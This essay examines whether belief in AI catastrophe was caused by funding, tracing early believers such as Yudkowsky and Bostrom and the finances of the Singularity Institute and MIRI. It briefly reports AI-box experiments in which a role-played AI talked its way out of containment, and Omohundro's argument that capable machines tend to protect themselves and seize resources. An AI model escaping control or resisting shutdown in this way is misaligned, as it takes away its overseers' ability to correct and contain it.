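# Did concern about AI catastrophe come before the money? The chronology and opportunity-cost replies to the charge of paid-for belief

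## The charge that AI risk beliefs are paid for, and two replies

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a lasting disaster of similar size, such as people permanently losing control of their own future. People who work on the subject often give their estimate of its likelihood as a percentage, called p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives figures of 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher". These are best guesses, since no scientific method exists for working out the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes.

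Some critics think estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are high because the people making them earn a living from the danger. This incentive charge holds that money, jobs or standing have raised the estimates above what the evidence supports. Defenders tend to give one of two replies. The chronology reply is that people held the belief before there was much money in it, roughly from 2000 to 2014. The opportunity-cost reply is that many of those who warn could earn more elsewhere (an opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative a person gives up).

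"Elsewhere" mostly means in capabilities research, the branch of AI research meant to make systems able to do more. Safety research is the branch meant to keep them from causing serious harm. Three organisations come up constantly in the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to the human species, and Oxford closed it in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a priority area in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. It grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence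 how to do the most good with their money and time.

### The charge in its makers' words

The best-known version comes from *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023), an essay that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published on the firm's website in June 2023. He borrowed a story that economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers wanted one because it let them sell illegal drink at a profit. The Baptists of AI, he wrote, are true believers: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to shut out their competitors. He also thought that some apparent Baptists, the people who make a profession of AI safety, AI ethics or AI risk, were really bootleggers. "They are paid to be doomers," he wrote, and he advised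 readers to discount what they say accordingly.

Andreessen counted anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" as a probable bootlegger. Links in that passage lead to a grant announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute and to Stanford. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed the Stanford link and found researchers already employed by the university who had looked into AI and reported many benefits along with some worries. Jacobs called the description of them as people paid to attack AI a plain lie. His objection also applies beyond Stanford, because nearly everyone who studies anything draws a salary for it, so a salary alone doesn't show that someone paid for the conclusion.

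Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, tried to document who paid whom, which Andreessen had not done. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", she told readers to "follow the money" and counted half a billion dollars from effective altruist organisations since 2014. Her sequel, Techdirt's *2024*, puts the total at $1.6 billion and the number of organisations in the hundreds. She concluded that concern about AI extinction is a top-down movement funded by a few billionaires, not a grassroots one.

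David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up her research in November 2025 and called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks argued donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, against 39% in the United States. The gap is real, but the two countries differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in each. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about. If he is right, the poll is poor evidence of the donors' influence.

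Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that technology had "drastically improved human well-being", that AI nonetheless brings some unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. This defends the purpose of the grants but doesn't address how a grant affects its recipient's opinions.

The charge returned more forcefully in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. His resignation post warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and drew more than 100 million views in a day. Within a week, Scribner (2026) reported attacks on effective altruism by senior administration figures in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Trump called the risk a hoax, and a White House memo described the movement as catastrophist and sectarian, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el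 altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, by student journalists at The Stanford Review, traced the careers and donors of the people behind a call for slower AI development and alleged a premeditated campaign. Sacks's phrase is still in use, and appears in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

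Several of the accusers also have money at stake. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, granted that many well-funded groups publicise AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but he found industry insiders and political groups promoting the claim that safety advocates run a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign". Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that marketing agencies offered social-media personalities deals such as $5,000 a video to spread a message about the threat from China for Build American AI, an industry-aligned group. This doesn't clear the people who warn, but anyone who gives less weight to testimony because of money has to do so for both sides, and then has to look at the arguments anyway. Andreessen himself wrote that impugning motives was not enough, and went on to argue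 that a machine cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive.

### Five different claims

Critics slide between at least five claims when they say that money is behind the belief.

1. Lying: people who do not think the risk is high say that it is, because they are paid to.
2. Origin: people sincerely think the risk is high, and pay is what first led them to think so.
3. Maintenance: whatever first led people to the belief, pay now keeps them from giving it up.
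4. Spread: pay decides which people the public and politicians hear.
5. Inflation: people would worry about AI without pay, but pay pushes up the number they give.

Hardly anyone argues at length that people who warn of AI catastrophe are lying, though that suggestion gives the charge much of its sting. A commenter on Weiss-Blatt's first review called AI risk "a good grift". Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers" invites the same reading, but he had already conceded that they would pass a polygraph. Even Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and a harsh critic of Coxon, conceded in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

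The claims about origin, maintenance and inflation can all be true without anyone lying. They require only motivated reasoning, which is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true or profits from it, usually without noticing. Weiss-Blatt comes closest to the claim about origin when she describes recruitment at elite universities as a "bait-and-switch", in which students who come to help the poor end up trying to prevent a robot apocalypse. Even in that case, money influences belief only indirectly, because it pays for the outreach and students may or may not find the argument convincing.

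Because p(doom) reduces a whole outlook to one number, it is easy to confuse the claim that money inflated a belief with the claim that money created it. Suppose a researcher would have said 5% as an unpaid hobbyist and says 20% as a salaried one. She was already worried before she was paid, but her salary may have raised her estimate by fifteen points. Fifteen years of progress in AI may also explain the increase. Without an agreed method for estimating the risk, it is hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is right, and probably hard for her too.

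The charge about spread differs from the others because it can be true even if every estimate is honest and unaffected by pay. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 80 put the risk at 1% and 20 put it at 20%, for an average of 4.8%. If a donor gives salaries, press officers and conference slots only to the worried 20, the field will seem to the public to agree on 20%, though nobody has changed their mind or lied. Most of the concrete evidence critics offer concerns spread. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a fellowship that places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and other outlets, and pays their salaries with money from donors close to effective altruism. Over a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credits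 that spending with creating a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

Money can also keep people quiet. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico report on the movement's influence in Washington, an AI and biosecurity researcher complained that policy staff were skipping the question of whether the risk exists. The researcher would speak only anonymously, "to avoid losing funding". One anonymous source is thin evidence, but in this case fear of losing money affected what the researcher would say in public, even though the researcher had not adopted the funders' view.

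### Doom as advertising

The incentive charge often comes with a different accusation, that AI companies talk of doom to sell their products. The reasoning is that a machine that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors or customers may want a machine that powerful. Emily Bender (2024) made this case early, in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, and added that the talk was distracting policymakers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared the companies with the American tobacco firms whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer bad findings by calling for more research. On his account, AI firms use talk of future harms to draw attention away from present ones, whereas tobacco firms sowed doubt about a present harm. Andreessen makes a similar charge against the chief executives he calls bootleggers,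 but in his version they use the fear to win favourable regulation.

Weiss-Blatt and Sacks have in mind donors who pay nonprofits and researchers to worry, while Bender and Kayser-Bril have in mind companies that gain sales, or time free of regulation, when other people worry. The accusation about advertising also doesn't require sincere belief, since an executive could think the risk negligible and still find it useful to mention.

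Coxon anticipated the charge, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a stronger reply in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He wrote that current employees of AI companies rarely speak in public about extinction because their employers discourage it, mainly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission, and that the most worried feel they must resign to talk. A company that wanted to spread the fear would not discourage its employees from voicing it. This is a good argument against the idea that worried researchers are part of a sales campaign. It is a weaker defence of chief executives, who speak about the danger whenever they like, and a firm that used doom as advertising might well prefer to leave the message to a few practised speakers.

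Neither standard reply does much to answer the accusation about advertising. A company can use an old, sincerely held idea to sell its products, and a safety researcher's modest pay is no evidence of the motives of the person who runs the company.

### The two replies, premise by premise

People mostly make both replies in passing. Another reader, commenting under Weiss-Blatt's 2023 review, made both in one paragraph, writing that the central "doomers" had been setting out their concerns for more than a decade and had taken "low-paying jobs" to do it. The chronology reply has the following steps.

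1. Between about 2000 and 2014, a number of people believed that advanced AI might well cause a catastrophe.
2. In those years the belief brought them little money, few jobs and little standing, and they had no good reason to expect more later.
3. A reward that people neither have nor expect cannot lead them to a belief.
4. So money, jobs and standing did not lead these people to theirs.

The critics' own material gives the first two premises some support. Andreessen mentioned believers who say they have studied the subject for decades, and Weiss-Blatt's count of the money starts in 2014. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* dates Yudkowsky's warnings to the 2000s. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, cited Alan Turing's warning in the 1950s, but this is a weaker form of the reply, because people can still adopt an old idea for the salary.

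The conclusion concerns only the origin of the belief, and only for the people in the first premise. It also makes it unlikely that they were lying for pay at the time. To extend it to people who joined later, a defender has to add that the newcomers believe for the same reasons as the pioneers. To answer the charge of inflation, the defender needs the pioneers' early numbers as well as evidence of their early belief. Early dates cannot settle the charges about maintenance and spread, because both concern what money does after it arrives. Goertzel's attack on Coxon shows that chronology does little to answer a critic concerned with spread. He complains that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before any AI company hired him, and that an organised network then helped him find an audience.

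The opportunity-cost reply starts from the present day.

1. Many safety researchers have the skills to get jobs in capabilities research.
2. Those jobs would pay them more, counting both salary and equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the employer).
3. People whose beliefs followed the money would hold the beliefs that suit the better-paid job.
4. These researchers do the worse-paid work and go on warning.
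5. So money does not explain what they believe.

The opportunity-cost reply is aimed first at the charge of lying, since someone willing to say anything for pay would presumably say it where the pay is best. It also has some force against the charge about origin, and it can apply to people who arrived after the donors did, which the chronology reply cannot. It is weaker against maintenance and inflation because of its third premise. A researcher who turned down a capabilities job years ago may now depend on a grant she could lose if she lowered her estimate, and having refused the salary does not make her less dependent on the grant. The reply does not address spread, because a donor can choose whom to amplify from among people who are all sincere and underpaid.

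## Who believed in AI catastrophe before 2015, and how strongly

The chronology reply depends on people having believed in AI catastrophe before the money came. Some did, and much of their writing is still online, but it ranges from describing a research topic to making something close to a prediction. Yudkowsky, the person mentioned most often in the argument, started out trying to build a superhuman machine as fast as he could.

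### The forerunners

Turing's warning, which Singer cited, comes from a 1951 talk in Manchester. Turing thought that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He didn't suggest doing anything about it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, was more specific in a 1960 article on automation. He argued that if a machine works too fast for people to step in and correct it, they need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited him in 2016 with stating the problem clearly, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*.

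In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, made an argument that later writers rely on. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

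Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule), and he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

None of these four men made a living from the warning. Most other people who wrote about superhuman machines looked forward to them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines humanity's "mind children", and in 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a technological utopia. The organisations that later warned about AI developed in close contact with transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds with technology, so many of the people who worried early had started as enthusiasts.

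### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, when he was seventeen. The singularity, as he used the word, begins when minds smarter than human ones appear, and he wanted it to begin soon. In a 2008 autobiographical post, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that he took no account of danger from AI in his plans from 1996 to 2000. He wanted any kind of superintelligence, built by any method that seemed like it might work, and preferably by every method at once in a new Manhattan Project. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have good aims without anyone supplying them.

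Yudkowsky did expect a catastrophe in those years, but from nanotechnology. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a message he sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1999. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. He thought a war fought with nanotechnology might come as early as 2003 and would probably come before 2015, while his own AI project might succeed in 2006 if everything went well. He saw AI as the way to prevent the catastrophe, and asked his readers whether they now saw "why I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". A critic could fairly take this message as evidence of an alarmist temperament, but it is poor evidence that money led him to believe in AI risk, because he didn't yet believe in it.

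According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he and his two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, started the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and its tax forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders had at least thought about whether the machine would be friendly. On the institute's website in October 2000, quoted in the satirical post, they asked whether superhuman minds would be friendly to humanity and answered "Yes" for their own design. They guessed that their AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

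In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in machines that can make and carry out plans in the real world. He called AI an existential risk, Bostrom's term for a risk that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom had listed eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, ranked by probability, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

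Yudkowsky gave no probability of his own. The percentages in the text only illustrate a point about panic. In his example, one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and otherwise carries a 90% risk of extinction, while another carries a 20% risk. Frightened people may prefer the first because it offers some hope of complete safety, even though its total risk of extinction is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

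In 2001 he advised building Friendly AI quickly. Computing power was growing every year, and he thought more of it would make AI easier to build without making it easier to make friendly. Delay would therefore increase the danger, until any good hacker could build a dangerous machine or someone could produce one by accident. He also thought a safe AI would protect people from nanotechnology better than safe nanotechnology would protect them from AI. He opposed regulation because he expected Congress or a committee to enforce unworkable rules, and he opposed Joy's proposal because the countries that gave up AI would leave it to those that didn't. He also expected safety to take little work. He thought even a rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI.

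Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, endorsed the book as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, and he attacked Coxon in 2026. So at least one of today's harsh critics knew the early believers well and worked with them.

According to Yudkowsky, the book changed his plans very little. He later said that Friendly AI had been a contingency plan for him in 2001, which let him admit first a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance, without having to stop. The dates support his account. In July 2001, a month after the book came out, the institute announced that it had begun work on Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

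Yudkowsky placed the real break in 2002. That April he announced a draft paper on general intelligence, and a reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that the AI in it looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard to build. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was working on. Its plot depended on a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen, with no mind behind it. He already had human intelligence and natural selection as examples of things that produce improbable results. This third example led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers the future into a small part of what is possible.

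This idea matters to the argument about risk because it separates a machine's ability from its aims. Such a machine has a model that connects possible actions to their outcomes and a rule for ranking those outcomes. Nothing in the model requires the rule to be good, so an extremely capable machine could still fill the universe with paperclips. When he re-examined his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

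Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated this realisation to late 2002 and wrote that it finally made him stop and admit he wasn't ready to build anything. But he was writing about six years later, and he warned in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he wasn't sure what order the events had happened in, "let alone what year". A commenter under that post thought most of them had happened about a year earlier.

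Some of the story can be checked against records from the time. The 2001 book shows that he took the danger seriously enough to write about it at length. In March and July 2002 he also ran two experiments in which he played an AI locked in a box and another person played its gatekeeper, and both times the AI got out. This is some evidence that, several months before his supposed awakening, he already doubted that people could keep a dangerous AI contained. There is little evidence for the awakening itself, or for the decision to stop, except his own recollection. The end of Flare fits that recollection, but he told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and its official mission didn't change until 2007.

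Yudkowsky told part of the story again in a recent forum comment, after another commenter suggested that he would lose his income if he decided the risk was low. He replied that he had already changed the institute's mission sharply in 2001, when he realised that alignment "might need to be a thing". (Alignment is now the usual word for giving an AI the aims its makers intend.) He said he had told the institute's main financial backer, who had until then been paying for it to build AI as fast as possible. He was defending himself, more than twenty years after the event, but his claim about 2001 is modest and matches the book, which the institute published under its own name that June. There seems to be no independent record of the conversation with the backer.

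By the middle of 2001, Yudkowsky thought that AI might be catastrophic. By the end of 2002, he had probably become convinced that it would be, unless someone first solved a hard problem. Both dates are early enough to support the chronology reply. The institute's first money came from someone who wanted AI built fast, so it can hardly have been a reward for worrying about catastrophe.

### What the others claimed

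Bostrom was a lecturer at Yale when he wrote *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that humanity suffers any existential disaster below 25%. This is the closest estimate to a p(doom) in the early literature, but it covers all existential risks, including nuclear war and engineered disease, as well as AI. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence early, because he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with the other risks.

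By 2003 Bostrom had moved to Oxford. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The example illustrates how a machine could kill everyone without hating anyone. It does not show how likely this is, and Bostrom still thought the safest course was to develop superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

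The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner discussed the danger from AI at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004). MIRI later remarked that he seemed to have reached his view independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Unlike them, he worried mainly that machines might become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species".

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a small firm called Self-Aware Systems, gave a more general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has more resources and doesn't change its goal. A capable machine will therefore tend to protect itself and gather resources, even if its designers only asked it to play chess, unless they take care to prevent it. Omohundro gave no numerical estimate of the danger.

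Yudkowsky's chapter in the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* also came out in 2008, though he wrote it in 2005. By then he no longer had the confidence he had shown in 2001. He thought people tend to believe they understand AI when they do not, and he divided failures into two kinds. Builders could make a machine that doesn't do what they intended, or they could intend the wrong thing and make a machine that does it. He treated AI as one of the gravest dangers of the century, again without giving a probability.

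Yudkowsky spent the last weeks of 2008 debating AI catastrophe with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in posts later collected as a book. They disagreed about speed. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Hanson expected progress to be spread over many firms and machines, as with other technologies, so that no single one would get far enough ahead to take over. Hanson had founded the blog where both men wrote, so he had heard the case for alarm as often as anyone. Even the small circle that discussed the belief at this early stage was divided over it.

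A few numerical estimates survive from before 2015. In 2008, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at a conference on catastrophic risks, and the median answer was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. People who attend such a conference are not a random sample, but very few of them could have been making a living from AI risk in particular.

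In 2008, Shane Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that it was risky to work out how to make an AI friendly without a concrete design for the AI, because someone else would probably build a powerful one first. By 2011 he had co-founded DeepMind, which aimed to build general AI. He told an interviewer from the website LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked about the chance that human extinction would follow soon after human-level AI, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

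Legg is probably the strongest example for the chronology reply. He gave a numerical estimate early, and his fortune depended on a company that a general fear of AI could only have hurt. His range of 5% to 50% includes the 10% and 20% that people commonly give today, which is awkward for critics. But giving such a wide range is close to saying he didn't know, so it is less helpful to anyone defending a precise figure.

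Mainstream computer scientists came to the subject late. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, and his co-author Peter Norvig first mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the 2009 edition of their standard textbook. In 2014 Russell began to warn the public. He wrote in a newspaper, with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. Later that year he gave a technical reason. If a system controls many variables and its objective mentions only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

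Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, drew the earlier arguments together and concluded that, unless the control problem was solved, existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence. This was a stronger claim than any he had made in 2002 or 2003, but he didn't attach an overall probability to it.

| Text | Author's job at the time | How strong the claim was |
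|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Researcher at the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded | Leading risk; no probability; build Friendly AI soon |
| Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002) | Lecturer in philosophy, Yale | Leading risk, fourth of eleven; at least 25% for all existential risks together |
| Bostrom, *Ethical Issues* (2003) | Research fellow, Oxford | Problem worth study; no probability |
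| Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) | Head of a small AI firm | Problem worth study; no probability |
| Yudkowsky, chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | Researcher at the Singularity Institute | Leading risk; no probability |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, debate (2008) | Economics professor; researcher at the Singularity Institute | Hanson doubtful of a sudden takeover; Yudkowsky as in his chapter |
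| Legg, interview (2011) | Co-founder of DeepMind | Leading risk; stated probability, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Russell, articles (2014) | Professor of computer science, Berkeley | Problem worth urgent study; no probability |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Professor and institute director, Oxford | Plausible default outcome; no overall probability |

### How far the premise reaches

The premise is true, but only of a small group. Five people other than Hanson wrote the texts in the table, and Joy and Posner bring the number to seven. The Singularity Institute had four full-time employees, including Yudkowsky, when GiveWell (2011) interviewed its staff in February 2011. Including people at the Oxford institute and the more active volunteers, the identifiable early believers probably number a few dozen. Many more people read the blogs, but nobody counted how many were persuaded. Few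 of the people building AI were believers. In an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said that the level of concern he would consider reasonable was "way, way beyond" anything he saw in AI projects. Defending the thousands who have taken up the subject since then against the charge of paid-for belief requires a separate argument.

Several of today's claims, including the claim that the danger is close, are also newer than the belief in AI catastrophe. Nothing in the early texts supports Coxon's date, the end of this decade. The Singularity Institute offered dates in 2000, but its best guess was wrong.

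Another is that the present way of building AI is dangerous. In 2000 the institute's founders planned to design a mind part by part, and expressly denied that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". Today's leading systems came largely from adding both. Omohundro's argument may well apply to these systems too, since it doesn't depend on how a machine is made, but someone had to make that case afresh after 2014.

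The call to slow AI down is also recent, at least among these people. Joy wanted to stop some research in 2000, and Yudkowsky wrote several pages arguing against him. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wanted superintelligence sooner, as long as its makers were careful.

The newest of these claims is that the problem will not be solved in time. In the same forum comment, Yudkowsky dated his second major change of mind to the early 2020s, when he announced that technical work on alignment would probably not succeed soon enough and MIRI turned mainly to warning the public. He reached this more pessimistic view after the large donors had arrived, so the chronology reply does not apply to it. He may still have been right to change his mind, and twenty years of watching the field is a good reason to do so.

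## What holding the belief paid before 2015

The second premise of the chronology reply is that in the early years the belief brought little money, few jobs and little standing, and that believers had no good reason to expect more. Money is the easiest of these to check, because American charities report their finances to the tax authority every year on Form 990, and the Singularity Institute's filings go back to 2000. The totals were tiny, as the premise requires, but a few people lived on the money, and from 2006 a few wealthy donors supplied most of it.

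### The Singularity Institute's accounts

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in April 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) announced this on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, and wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The Singularity Institute planned to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself, and had begun promoting Friendly AI to other AI projects. People who gave in 2001 were therefore mainly funding an attempt to build a superhuman machine, and only secondarily a warning about such machines.

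From 2002 to 2005 the institute (SIAI) paid Yudkowsky through research grants. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), a prospective donor's LessWrong analysis of the institute's tax filings, notes that the early grants were for work relevant to the Singularity, AI or Friendly AI. Yudkowsky would have qualified for them whether or not he was worried about AI. The institute filed the short tax form for small charities from 2002 to 2004, and it ended 2004 with about $32,000 in hand.

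The institute's finances improved after it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations between December 2005 and February 2006, and the campaign reached the full amount, according to Timelines. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers shortly before the campaign ended. In 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. In 2009 the institute took in $631,794 but reported a theft of $118,803 by two former employees. According to *SIAI Fundraising*, the remaining money would not pay for a year of operations.

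More detailed figures begin in 2010. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from the filings, lists these amounts, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Spending | Officers' pay | Other wages | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 645 | 201 | 0 | 440 |
| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 956 | 294 | 27 | 430 |
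| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 1,314 | 240 | 189 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 702 | 221 | 80 | 1,778 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 948 | 185 | 254 | 2,186 |

Donations exceeded total income in 2014 because the institute lost about $129,000 on assets it sold. Over the five years it spent about $4.6 million, including $1.7 million on wages, and received about $5 million in donations, equal to about 0.3 percent of the $1.6 billion that Weiss-Blatt later counted.

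Much of the money came from people whose names are public. Thiel gave about $250,000 in the year before February 2011. Edwin Evans and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts in a campaign from December 2010 to January 2011. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the digital payment system Ripple, gave $500,000 worth of its currency, equal to about 40% of that year's donations. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Thiel's foundation, Tallinn, Evans and McCaleb among the roughly ten contributors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000.

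The Future of Humanity Institute, the other main employer, opened in 2005 as part of a new Oxford school funded by James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the institute's 2013 budget at about $1 million. The institute studied threats to humanity in general, so only part of that budget went to AI.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the two institutes together spent $1.75 million in 2014, when they did almost all the work on AI safety. MIRI spent about $950,000 of this, which leaves about $800,000 for Oxford, a plausible share of its budget. The estimate covers only organisations explicitly aiming to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It excludes computer scientists whose research on verifying and controlling software might have helped incidentally. The article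 assumes that by 2016 one safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the whole field's 2014 spending would have paid for fewer than six people.

### What people earned

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the Singularity Institute's staff about pay. They told him, in rough figures, that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Three others received room, board and $1,500 a month. The remaining visiting fellows, who lived and worked with the staff for a few months, got only room and board. The staff put spending at about $500,000 a year and income at $500,000 to $700,000, and the filing for 2010 shows that both were somewhat higher.

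The median American software developer earned about $90,000 in 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and developers in the Bay Area generally earned more. Yudkowsky earned a little less than that median, and his colleagues earned far less. He and Vassar reported working 60 hours a week. If that is right, Yudkowsky earned about $26 an hour, while a developer earning the median for a 40-hour week made about $43.

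*SIAI Fundraising* concluded that Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer in private industry. Perhaps he could, but an employer would have had to overlook an unusual record. By 2011 he was known mainly for essays, and the programming language he had started was long abandoned. Software pay may be the wrong comparison for the other staff too. A commenter on the same page looked through the institute's staff list and thought most of them weren't computer scientists. For a young philosopher, $36,000 and interesting colleagues may not have been much worse than the alternatives.

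The commenters also argued about whether Yudkowsky was overpaid. One thought he was using the institute's funds to live in "relative luxury" in one of the most expensive places on Earth while asking other people to give up part of their income to save the world. Another calculated that the $95,550 on the 2009 filing came to roughly $50,000 after tax, enough to support a frugal couple in the Bay Area and not much more. Yudkowsky thought the filing overstated his pay because a payroll mistake had counted his January 2010 salary in 2009, and said that $84,000 sounded right. By either figure, he earned a comfortable professional salary, but hardly enough to tempt a capable person to invent a catastrophe.

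Most early believers got no pay. Michael Anissimov volunteered for the institute for two years before it made him its advocacy director in 2004. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations. MIRI counts 4,488 donors since its foundation, though many gave after 2014. The ordinary LessWrong reader who took AI risk seriously enough to act on it ended up out of pocket.

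### When a few people live on the money

A small budget can still influence the people who depend on it. The influence depends on how much of their own income they would lose by changing their minds, and Yudkowsky would probably have lost nearly all of his. Under *SIAI Fundraising*, he wrote that he spent about as much as he earned and was not saving for retirement. A man with no savings and one employer, even a tiny one, is in a weaker position than a software company that could lose a customer in a market worth billions.

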